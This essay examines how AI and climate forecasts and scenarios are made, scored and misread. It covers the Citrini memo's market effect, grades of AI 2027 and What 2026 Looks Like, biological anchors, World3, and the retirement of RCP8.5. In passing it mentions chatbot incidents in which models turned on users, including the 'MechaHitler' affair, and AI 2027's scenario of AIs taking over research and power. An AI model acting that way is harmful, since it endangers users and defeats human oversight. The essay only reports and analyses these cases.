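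Equations can make guesses seem more authoritative. In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate summaries of research papers, one of which had an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. Readers trained in the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the summary with the meaningless equation higher, while those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not. Many policymakers and journalists are trained in the humanities or social sciences, and the AI timelines models they read about contain many equations.

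Readers don't always defer to a model, though. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people who had not seen the algorithm fail followed the same advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Most readers of an AI timelines model are like Logg's participants, because they have not yet seen it fail. An outsider can show them a failure by running the model backwards, as titotal did with the one behind *AI 2027*.

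### The Citrini memo

On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay, written with Alap Shah, in the form of a market memo from June 2028. In Fortune's (2026) summary of the scenario, AI has displaced white-collar workers on a large scale, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% and prices are spiralling downwards. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it was meant to model a possibility that others had neglected.

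*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* combines a vivid story with precise numbers. According to extracts in a LessWrong post of the same name, the essay opens with an unemployment rate 0.3 points higher than the market expected. The decimal only makes the fiction look like a real memo, where such a figure would come from a statistical office's measurements.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1.04%. Companies mentioned in the essay fell much further. Commenters on *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* recorded losses of 6.6% for the delivery company DoorDash, 5.8% for Mastercard and 7.2% for American Express, and noted that the Wall Street Journal had linked the sell-off to the essay. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the sell-off might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

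The fall in share prices also had other reported causes. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) lists President Trump's threat to raise tariffs to 15% and tension between the United States and Iran. It links the day's largest reported fall, 13.1% at IBM, to new coding tools from Anthropic. According to *Stock Market Update*, shares in the investment firms KKR and Blackstone had already begun to fall the week before, after news that Blue Owl Capital was limiting withdrawals.

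An event study can narrow down the causes. Analysts estimate how a share normally moves with the market and treat the rest of its movement as abnormal. For example, if American Express usually moves 1.2 times as much as the index, the market explains a fall of about 1.2% that Monday and the remaining 6% is abnormal. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an exploratory study of AI news around 24 February. The sharpest falls came in the group whose revenue was most directly threatened by faster modernisation, which suggests that investors distinguished between businesses instead of selling anything connected with AI. But the study's main window runs from one trading day before the event to one day after, so it covers the market's response to both the essay and Anthropic's tools and cannot separate the two.

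A fall in prices also doesn't prove that the story misled anybody. If the whole 1.04% fall was due to the essay, and share prices in Citrini's future would be 38% lower than otherwise, investors would have raised their probability of that future by only 2.7 percentage points (1.04 ÷ 38). That is reasonable if they had never considered it. The larger falls in payment companies' shares are harder to judge, because the essay singled those companies out.

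Others challenged the economics. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. The LessWrong commenters quoted Alex Armlovich, who argued that companies using robots can grow only by producing more, which raises real incomes, and that governments can restore any lost spending. Another commenter replied that the essay was about an unlikely but severe risk, which remains even if governments would probably respond well.

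Aberdeen Investments' *Fog of war* gave a 5% probability to a scenario based on the essay's disputed idea. The scenario would require AI to replace a wide range of service work, central banks to react too slowly, and the owners of capital to leave much of their extra income unspent. The probabilities of Aberdeen's eight scenarios add up to 155% because, the firm explains, several of them could happen within its three-year horizon. This would be the error that Tetlock's experts made only if scenarios that exclude one another totaled more than 100%. Three of the eight exclude one another because they assume different average oil prices for the same month, and their probabilities add up to 90%.

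The label on the essay may have made little difference to the market. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the reaction to that of listeners who mistook Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion for news, despite occasional announcements that it was a drama. The comparison is imperfect, since investors knew that the essay's events were set in 2028 and had not happened. Investors can know that a story is fiction and still sell because they find its mechanism plausible, or because they expect others to sell.

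### Forecasts that change what they describe

Selling because others will sell is a small example of what Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity, in which a forecast influences its own outcome. Optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent, which may speed up its development. Pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make governments complacent.

Their main historical example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The American semiconductor industry later used it as the baseline for its technology plans. Companies then invested to keep up because they would lose to competitors if they fell behind, and Moore himself called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The forecast was useful partly because it gave suppliers and chip makers a common date to work towards.

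Suppose chips would improve by 20% a year without any forecast, but companies invest to meet published forecasts, so each percentage point in a forecast adds half a point to the actual rate. A forecast of 40% then comes exactly true (20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40). A forecast of 60% produces 50%, so it is wrong but leads to faster progress than the accurate forecast.

Reflexivity also weakens some of the evidence for short AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals of where AI is heading, because investors are risking their own money. But if forecasts helped persuade those investors, citing the investment as support for the forecasts partly counts the same opinion twice. Forecasters and AI companies also belong to the same social networks, so their errors may be correlated.

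Warnings work in the other direction. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody acts and a 20% chance if governments do, and that governments will act only if a published estimate is 30% or more. Publishing 40% would lower the chance to 20%, while publishing 20% would leave it at 40%. No single published number can be correct, but a forecaster can publish a conditional forecast of 40% without action and 20% with it.

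## How well have past scenarios and models held up?

Stories and models make different kinds of claims about the future, so they need different tests. A forecaster's probability can be scored once we know whether the event happened. A set of storylines without probabilities can be checked for whether it included the outcome, and a single dated story for whether events came earlier or later than it described.

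### Three ways to keep score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a probability was from what happened:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In a survey analysed by Epoch AI, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers of its models during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts therefore have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Three related questions about one company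 are too few to separate skill from luck.

A scorer can turn a distribution over dates into a yes-or-no question by picking a date. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave about 30%. If the superhuman coder arrives by then, the published model will score 0.20 and the corrected one 0.49. If not, they will score 0.30 and 0.09. Adding up the scores for every possible date gives the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises a distribution for being too wide as well as for being in the wrong place. A very wide distribution is hard to contradict. Lifland's August 2026 forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave an 80% range for the Automated Coder that ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

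Sets of scenarios have a similar weakness. If planners build four scenarios by combining the two extremes of two drivers, one of the four will resemble the real outcome whatever happens. Shell's 1973 scenarios did better because they committed the company to expecting a supply disruption. A set can also become outdated at one end. Within three years, AI had passed the lowest capability level in the British government's scenarios for 2030.

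For a dated story, scorers can compare how long the story and the real world took to reach the same point:

pace = months in the story ÷ months in reality

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). This took six months instead of two, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as in the scenario.

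### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, the story that *AI 2027* continues, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. Some events seemed implausible to him as he wrote them, but he couldn't think of anything better. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

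The story drew partly on modelling. Kokotajlo based his estimate of how fast the cost of training AI would fall mainly on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that it would fall about 50% faster in the near term than Cotra expected.

Much of the technical story in Kokotajlo's scenario came true. Companies turned text predictors into chatbots, then had them write notes to themselves before answering, then combined them into teams of AI agents that resemble what he called "bureaucracies". He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a reader of the later grading pointed to a model trained that year with 3 × 10²⁵. In his scenario, AI assistants finally become useful for serious work in 2026.

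The story did worse on society. By 2026 its internet has split into territories with rival systems of censorship and propaganda, one of them built by a Christian coalition. New chip factories ease the chip shortage in 2024, and the text refers in passing to "Harris' election". Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo, who agreed that his propaganda predictions were basically wrong and that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He also expected AI agents to emerge from training on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research.

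*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is an outsider's grading of the 35 claims that the essay made about 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Every wrong claim was rated at least 3, so the essay's mistakes came from its bolder claims. Still, the grades are rough. The grader took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after consulting Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. The reported average is 1.43 points out of 2, but the counts in the table give 1.34 ((2 × 19 + 9) ÷ 35).

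Kokotajlo told Collier that he had worked out the next obvious step from existing technology and then "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". The technical parts fared better because, once a program can write text, making it write longer and check its work is a fairly natural next step. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics and culture offer no comparable trend lines, and finds the same division in *AI 2027*. That scenario has China gathering its AI companies into one project by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

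### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues stated that their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to grade the story as a forecast. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with events:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
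| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run larger than that of February 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Already substantial | Far behind |

Graders found that progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve that the authors first posted on their website.

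The AI Futures Project put progress at about 65% of the pace in the story. Averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second set is higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. For example, if those seven averaged 95% and the other eight 57%, the mean of all 15 would be 75%. If computing power were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four were each at 57%, the average would be 65%. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because computing power matters less to its forecasts than what AI can do with it. That is reasonable, but the data can't settle how to weight the predictions.

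The story's explosion in AI ability takes place during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from the choice of items, because the authors removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They calculated that at 75% of the story's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their largest miss was public attention to AI, which had barely moved in the survey they used. They also recorded misses on China's AI project and on security at American companies, which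 they judged weaker against AI agents than in the story.

The story's writers did all this grading themselves. Others can easily check the revenue figures, but the speed-up of AI research is the writers' own estimate. It fell behind partly because they had lowered their estimate of where it stood when the story began. They also decided what counted as fulfilling the verbal predictions. For example, in the story, 2025 has no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots turned on users unprompted. The writers left open whether the "MechaHitler" affair, in which a chatbot was partly prompted and partly acting on its own, broke that prediction. They did mark themselves down on the race between companies. The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead in the story, and they judged the real gap to be 0 to 2 months.

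Outsiders reached mixed conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put events about one month behind the story, since nearly everything scheduled for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The post noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify. They were also made only four months ahead. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected indirect measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while the research speed-up that drives the plot had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

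### What late 2026 does to the grades

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which roughly matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). They calculated that reality was now five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, which had previously been the furthest behind.

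The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any total acceleration between 1.3 and 3. That range would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 on the same scale, and at the low end the story would probably still be ahead of reality. The estimate also covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the figure is right, it is stronger evidence against the forecasters' model than against their story. Less than three months earlier, the model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters'. A 4% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. In these runs, the median date for a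 Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, was February 2027. Also requiring that the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May pushed the date later, because growth then had to be slower than in most of the surviving runs. Lifland and colleagues now all expect the milestone in 2027, but they could not determine why their model had been wrong.

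Revenue figures give a similar result. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the $38 billion in annual revenue that *AI 2027* gives its leading company in September 2026 with about $65 billion for Anthropic. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the previous 18 months, largely because most other forecasters expected much slower progress.

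The 65% is therefore best treated as a snapshot. A single pace would be accurate only if every part of the story moved at the same speed, but revenue ran ahead of the scenario while politics in China barely followed it. The story's largest claims, about AIs that take over research and then power, remain untested.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, forecast when AI might become transformative, meaning as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. It first estimated how much computing such an AI would need in training, by comparison with biology. One estimate near the low end was about 10²⁴ calculations, the number a brain performs in a billion seconds, or 32 years, at about 10¹⁵ a second. The high end was about 10⁴¹, for all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted several such estimates,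 or anchors, to produce a probability distribution over the computing required.

The second step was to work out how much developers could afford in each year:

effective compute = money spent × calculations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's effective compute. The median year was around 2050.

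The worst error was in the last term of the equation. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, it halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every 2.5 years gives a 4-fold gain, while halving every eight months gives a 181-fold gain (2^7.5). At Cotra's rate, a 181-fold gain would take almost 19 years, so algorithms had advanced about as far by 2025 as she assumed they would by 2039.

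A retrospective on the report, which appears beside a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reaches the same conclusion. The error in algorithmic progress was very large, and several smaller errors were in the same direction, so none cancelled out. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two guessed parameters. He was mainly worried about Moore's Law, the falling price of computing, and mentioned algorithms, which turned out to be the example that mattered, only second.

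The model's structure has held up better than its forecast date. Davidson's takeoff model uses the same anchors and gives a much earlier date with only its inputs updated. This supports writing assumptions down as separate parameters, because critics could find the bad one and replace it. But a reader in 2020 could not tell from the curve that the forecast depended so heavily on a single guess.

Cotra has continued to forecast and has made the same kind of error on a smaller scale. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half of the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reports that the best result rose from about 5 hours to about 12 within weeks, and calls her forecasts much too conservative. The 12-hour measurement was very noisy, with a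 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### World3

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and businesspeople. It simulates world population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources up to 2100, using Forrester's method of feedback loops. In the standard run, industry grows until extracting resources takes so much capital that too little remains for factories and farms. Output peaks early in the 21st century, and population falls some decades later.

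The central point is that growing use exhausts a fixed stock sooner than people expect. If a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it lasts:

T = ln(1 + r × s) / r

*The Limits to Growth* lists known oil reserves equal to 31 years of use at a constant rate. With use growing by 3.9% a year, they would last 20 years. Five times as much oil would last 50 years at that growth rate, compared with 155 years at constant use. The 20-year figure was a projection from known reserves, which kept growing as companies found more oil, but critics have often quoted it as a failed prediction that oil would run out by the early 1990s. The book gives the 50-year figure beside it, and also warns that the model's charts show tendencies of the system, not exact values for any year.

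Several researchers have since compared World3 with real-world data. In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, found that 30 years of observations matched the standard run well, but matched runs with better technology or deliberate limits on growth much less well. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with four runs and more data, and the standard run was no longer among the two closest. Those were a run with twice the resources, in which pollution causes the collapse, and a run with rapid technical progress, in which output declines but does not collapse.

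These matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Herrington noted that the runs often still differed little and that they separate much more after 2020. Almost any model of steady growth would have fitted the decades before then. The two curves that titotal fitted to METR's time horizons had the same problem, since they were similar over the past but gave wildly different values for 2030. World3's distinctive claim is the downturn, and data from before the downturn cannot test it. The best-matching run also changed between the 2008 and 2021 comparisons, which shows how weakly the data distinguish a collapse from a milder decline.

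### Forecasters without a model

The AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, asked people at the end of 2024 and in early 2025 to forecast AI progress during 2025. Of the 421 who took part, most had some experience of AI but few had much, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They used no common model, though many extended trends by hand. Epoch AI's analysis, written together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares the median forecasts with the results. Some participants also gave 80% ranges, which should contain the result about 80% of the time:

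| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
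| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The group predicted results on most tests of ability well but effects in the world poorly. It underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern threefold. The survey gave a months-old revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct baseline, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

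*AI 2027* can be compared with the survey on two points. Both were too optimistic about SWE-bench, with *AI 2027* predicting 85% by mid-2025 and the survey median at 88% by December. *AI 2027* was only 10% too low on the leading company's revenue, while the survey forecasts were far too low for three companies' combined revenue. *AI 2027* was based on more careful thought about how the companies would make money, but it was also published in April, so it could use several more months of data than the earliest survey respondents had.

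Forecasters who expected AI to outperform people by 2030 predicted results on the AI research benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other groups did worse. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who expected the slowest AI progress. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance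 by the end of 2027, which would give a Brier score of 0.86.

### Why this is no fair contest

Two stories, two models and a survey cannot show which method works better, and adding Shell's oil scenarios or the climate field's emissions pathways would leave the sample nearly as arbitrary. Most of these cases are included because they are famous. *What 2026 Looks Like* is well regarded today in large part because it came largely true, and Astral Codex Ten used that success to introduce *AI 2027*. If 100 people had written such stories in 2021 and each had a 5% chance of a similar result by luck, about five would have succeeded, and readers would now be discussing one of them. Biological anchors and World3 became well known before anyone could check them, so their errors remained visible.

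The works also made claims of different scope. Kokotajlo's essay contained dozens of small statements about the next five years, many of which could be right even if others were wrong. Cotra's report gave one probability distribution for the date of a milestone decades away, though critics could test its inputs much sooner. World3 simulated how a system behaves under stated assumptions. Kokotajlo argues that *AI 2027* is harder to get right than his essay in one respect, because it packs more technological changes into fewer years.

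The two methods are also not independent. The essay took its costs from Cotra's model, and Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay, later helped build the model that the AI Futures Project uses. Cotra's model assumed slower progress in algorithms than actually occurred. Kokotajlo had already adjusted that assumption in the right direction, which may have been due as much to his judgement as to his choice to write a story.

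*AI 2027* is a cleaner test than its predecessor because readers knew about it before its dates arrived. The probabilities its authors have published for 2027 are a cleaner test for the same reason, and anyone will be able to score them when the year is over.

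## What may each kind of scenario claim about AI?

Scorers can test only what a scenario's makers have claimed, and many makers don't make clear whether they mean that a future could happen, that it would follow from a certain decision, or that they expect it. Climate researchers have argued over such claims for 25 years. Their emissions pathway RCP8.5 is the best-documented case of readers treating a cautious claim as a forecast.

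### Claims in order of strength

Scenario makers can make five kinds of claim about a future, from weak to strong, and each needs different evidence. A recommendation is a separate kind of statement.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | The parts do not contradict one another | A check of each part against the others |
| Possible | No known fact or limit rules it out | Physical limits, available stocks, building times |
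| Plausible | Its likelihood is too high to ignore | Trends, comparable events, expert judgement |
| True if a condition holds | It would follow from the stated condition | A tested causal link between condition and result |
| Probable | It has a stated chance of happening | Records of similar events, or the forecaster's record on similar questions |
| Recommended | Its makers think people should bring it about | A forecast for each option, and stated values |

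Coherence is easy to achieve, even in a story about impossible events. In the data-centre example, the Build-out storyline was coherent but not possible, because it needed more electricity than the grid could supply. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes scenarios as accounts of "possible future developments", a definition that even an extremely unlikely future can meet.

Calling a scenario plausible involves a judgement about its likelihood. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the newest emissions scenarios for climate models and call a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood" of happening. They give no threshold, so a reader who ignores anything below 1% and one who ignores anything below 10% would accept different scenarios. They also call plausibility a subjective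 judgement that changes over time. The British government's AI scenarios had to pass a similar test, although the project left out likelihood.

A conditional claim gives more information about cause and effect than a claim that something is plausible, but it doesn't indicate whether the condition will be met. For example, "If every AI company stopped training new models tomorrow, demand for chips would fall" is almost certainly true, yet nobody expects the companies to stop.

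A recommendation can be sensible even if it is unlikely to be followed. A doctor can reasonably advise a patient to give up smoking while expecting the patient to keep smoking. But the doctor needs to know what would follow from each choice, and to have some reason to think the patient could stop.

### Why a detailed path has a small probability

Suppose a story about AI has five steps: investors keep paying for larger training runs, AI takes over coding, it then takes over AI research, no government intervenes, and a rival country steals the leading model. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 17% chance (0.7⁵ = 0.168). Ten such steps would lower that to 3%. Because of the conjunction fallacy, readers tend to find a story more likely as it gains steps.

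The story can still be the best single guess. If each of its five steps has a 70% chance of happening regardless of the others, the most probable of the 32 possible outcomes is that all five happen. But there is a 36% chance that exactly one step fails and a 31% chance that exactly two do. An author who correctly picks the most likely event at every step should therefore expect to get one or two of the five wrong.

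Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives the right answer only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps happened. Suppose a story has five steps and AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each step has a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 45% chance if it is slow, so its overall chance is 70%. Multiplying 70% five times gives 17%, but the whole story has a 40% chance ((0.95⁵ + 0.45⁵) ÷ 2 = 0.396). The steps tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on the speed of AI progress.

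A small probability for one route also doesn't make its outcome improbable. If AI could take over research by any of three independent routes, each with a 17% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43% (1 − 0.83³). A critic who splits one route into many steps and ignores the other routes can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

### Why overlapping scenarios cannot add up to 100%

Probabilities add up to 100% only if exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Sets of AI scenarios rarely meet this condition. The Government Office for Science says of its 2026 scenarios that the future "may involve elements from all scenarios", so more than one could come partly true.

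Suppose one scenario is about AI displacing many office workers, with a 60% chance, and another is about governments signing a binding AI treaty, with a 50% chance. The total of 110% is no error, as with Aberdeen's overlapping scenarios. To share out 100%, a forecaster has to divide the future into cases that exclude one another:

| | Treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Many office workers displaced | 30% | 30% |
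| Few office workers displaced | 20% | 20% |

The world will almost certainly not follow any of the seven emissions paths in Van Vuuren and colleagues' set exactly, so their combined probability is close to zero. A forecaster could give a meaningful probability only to a range of emissions. Many different societies could produce the same emissions, which is why Van Vuuren and colleagues call their storylines illustrative. The same approach would suit AI. A forecaster can estimate the chance that AI takes over coding by the end of 2028, and offer a detailed story as one of many ways it might happen.

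### The dispute over probabilities

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) presents a set of emissions scenarios for the century to 2100. It states that no scenario is the most likely and assigns no probabilities to any of them. It also warns that the spread of the scenarios does not represent their likelihood.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know whether four degrees of warming has a 2% or a 40% chance. If the experts don't give the odds, the engineer still has to choose a height, and so has to guess the odds with less knowledge.

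Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. They argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made, and researchers cannot rerun a century to count how often people make each choice.

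Refusing to give probabilities does not stop users from assuming them. Suppose a set has six scenarios, two of which exceed four degrees of warming. A user who treats all six as equally likely will put the chance of that much warming at 33%. If the makers add two more such scenarios to explore the risks better, that estimate rises to 50%, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

Past projections of energy use had been consistently overconfident, and in 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines made the problem worse. Detail makes a story seem more likely and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. People who relied on a few unranked stories would therefore underestimate how widely the future could vary. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to tailor projections to particular needs and attach probabilities to them.

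Both sides thought emissions were hard to predict, but they disagreed about how to express the uncertainty. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, lists economic and geopolitical change, the pace of development in poorer countries and the cost of technology among the reasons uncertainty grows further into the future. A forecaster who knows little can give a very wide range, and Grubler and Nakicenovic's worry applies mainly to narrow ranges that hide how much of the figure is opinion.

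Whether a scenario should come with probabilities may depend on who uses it. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 report for the US Climate Change Science Program, distinguishes scenarios that serve a specific decision from those that frame a broad policy debate. An engineer needs probabilities, while a parliament debating whether to have a climate policy at all may learn more from seeing how different the outcomes could be.

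Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities for their scenarios, though they expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in between. Other researchers have recently published probabilistic emissions projections, but Van Vuuren's team thinks these rest on judgements that few in the field share.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is one of the representative concentration pathways, which climate modellers began using in the early 2010s. The number stands for the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold.

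Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain the origin of RCP8.5 in *On the death of RCP8.5*. Energy modellers had published many baselines, which are scenarios with no new effort to limit climate change. The researchers who designed the pathways chose RCP8.5 to represent the high end of these, at around the 90th percentile. About one in ten published baselines was therefore higher, but this does not mean the world had a 10% chance of exceeding RCP8.5. Other baselines had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, a pathway with much less warming.

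A high baseline did not seem absurd in 2011. Global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars. But many people later presented RCP8.5 as the most likely result of doing nothing, or "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

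The large number of users made such a breakdown more likely. Parson (2008) had already observed in *Useful global-change scenarios* that climate scenarios have more users, with more varied needs, than scenarios in other fields, and that scenario makers can consult only some of these users. A researcher who studies crops or floods may take only the temperatures from a pathway and never see where that pathway stood among the baselines.

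Criticism of RCP8.5 grew from 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario, in which people turn coal into vehicle fuel after oil runs short. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and Ritchie estimated that business as usual would lead to about 3°C of warming. A year later, Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. By then climate modellers were using its successor, SSP5-8.5, which combined the same level of heating with the fossil-fuelled storyline of SSP5.

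On 7 April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of a new set of scenarios. They called the emissions of SSP5-8.5 "implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. By their definition, this means that the likelihood of such emissions has become negligible.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compared the old set with the final version of the new one, released on 1 September:

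| | SSP5-8.5 | New High | New Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | About 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total CO₂ emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | About 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Median warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

High assumes that governments undo existing climate policies, and Medium assumes that they keep the policies of 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario either. They also judge all the scenarios plausible, assuming that climate change does no damage to the economy. That assumption matters most for High, because the economy of a world 3.3°C warmer would probably grow more slowly and emit less.

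### Three readings of the retirement

Hausfather and colleagues think the lower figures partly reflect real progress. The old baselines averaged about 3.5°C of warming in 2100, and the preliminary version of Medium gave about 2.8°C, so policy and cheaper technology may have removed about 0.7°C. The full gap between RCP8.5 and Medium was 1.7°C, but the other 1°C is the difference between a high-end baseline and an average one, not forecast warming that was avoided. Hausfather and colleagues stress that nobody can know what would have happened without the progress.

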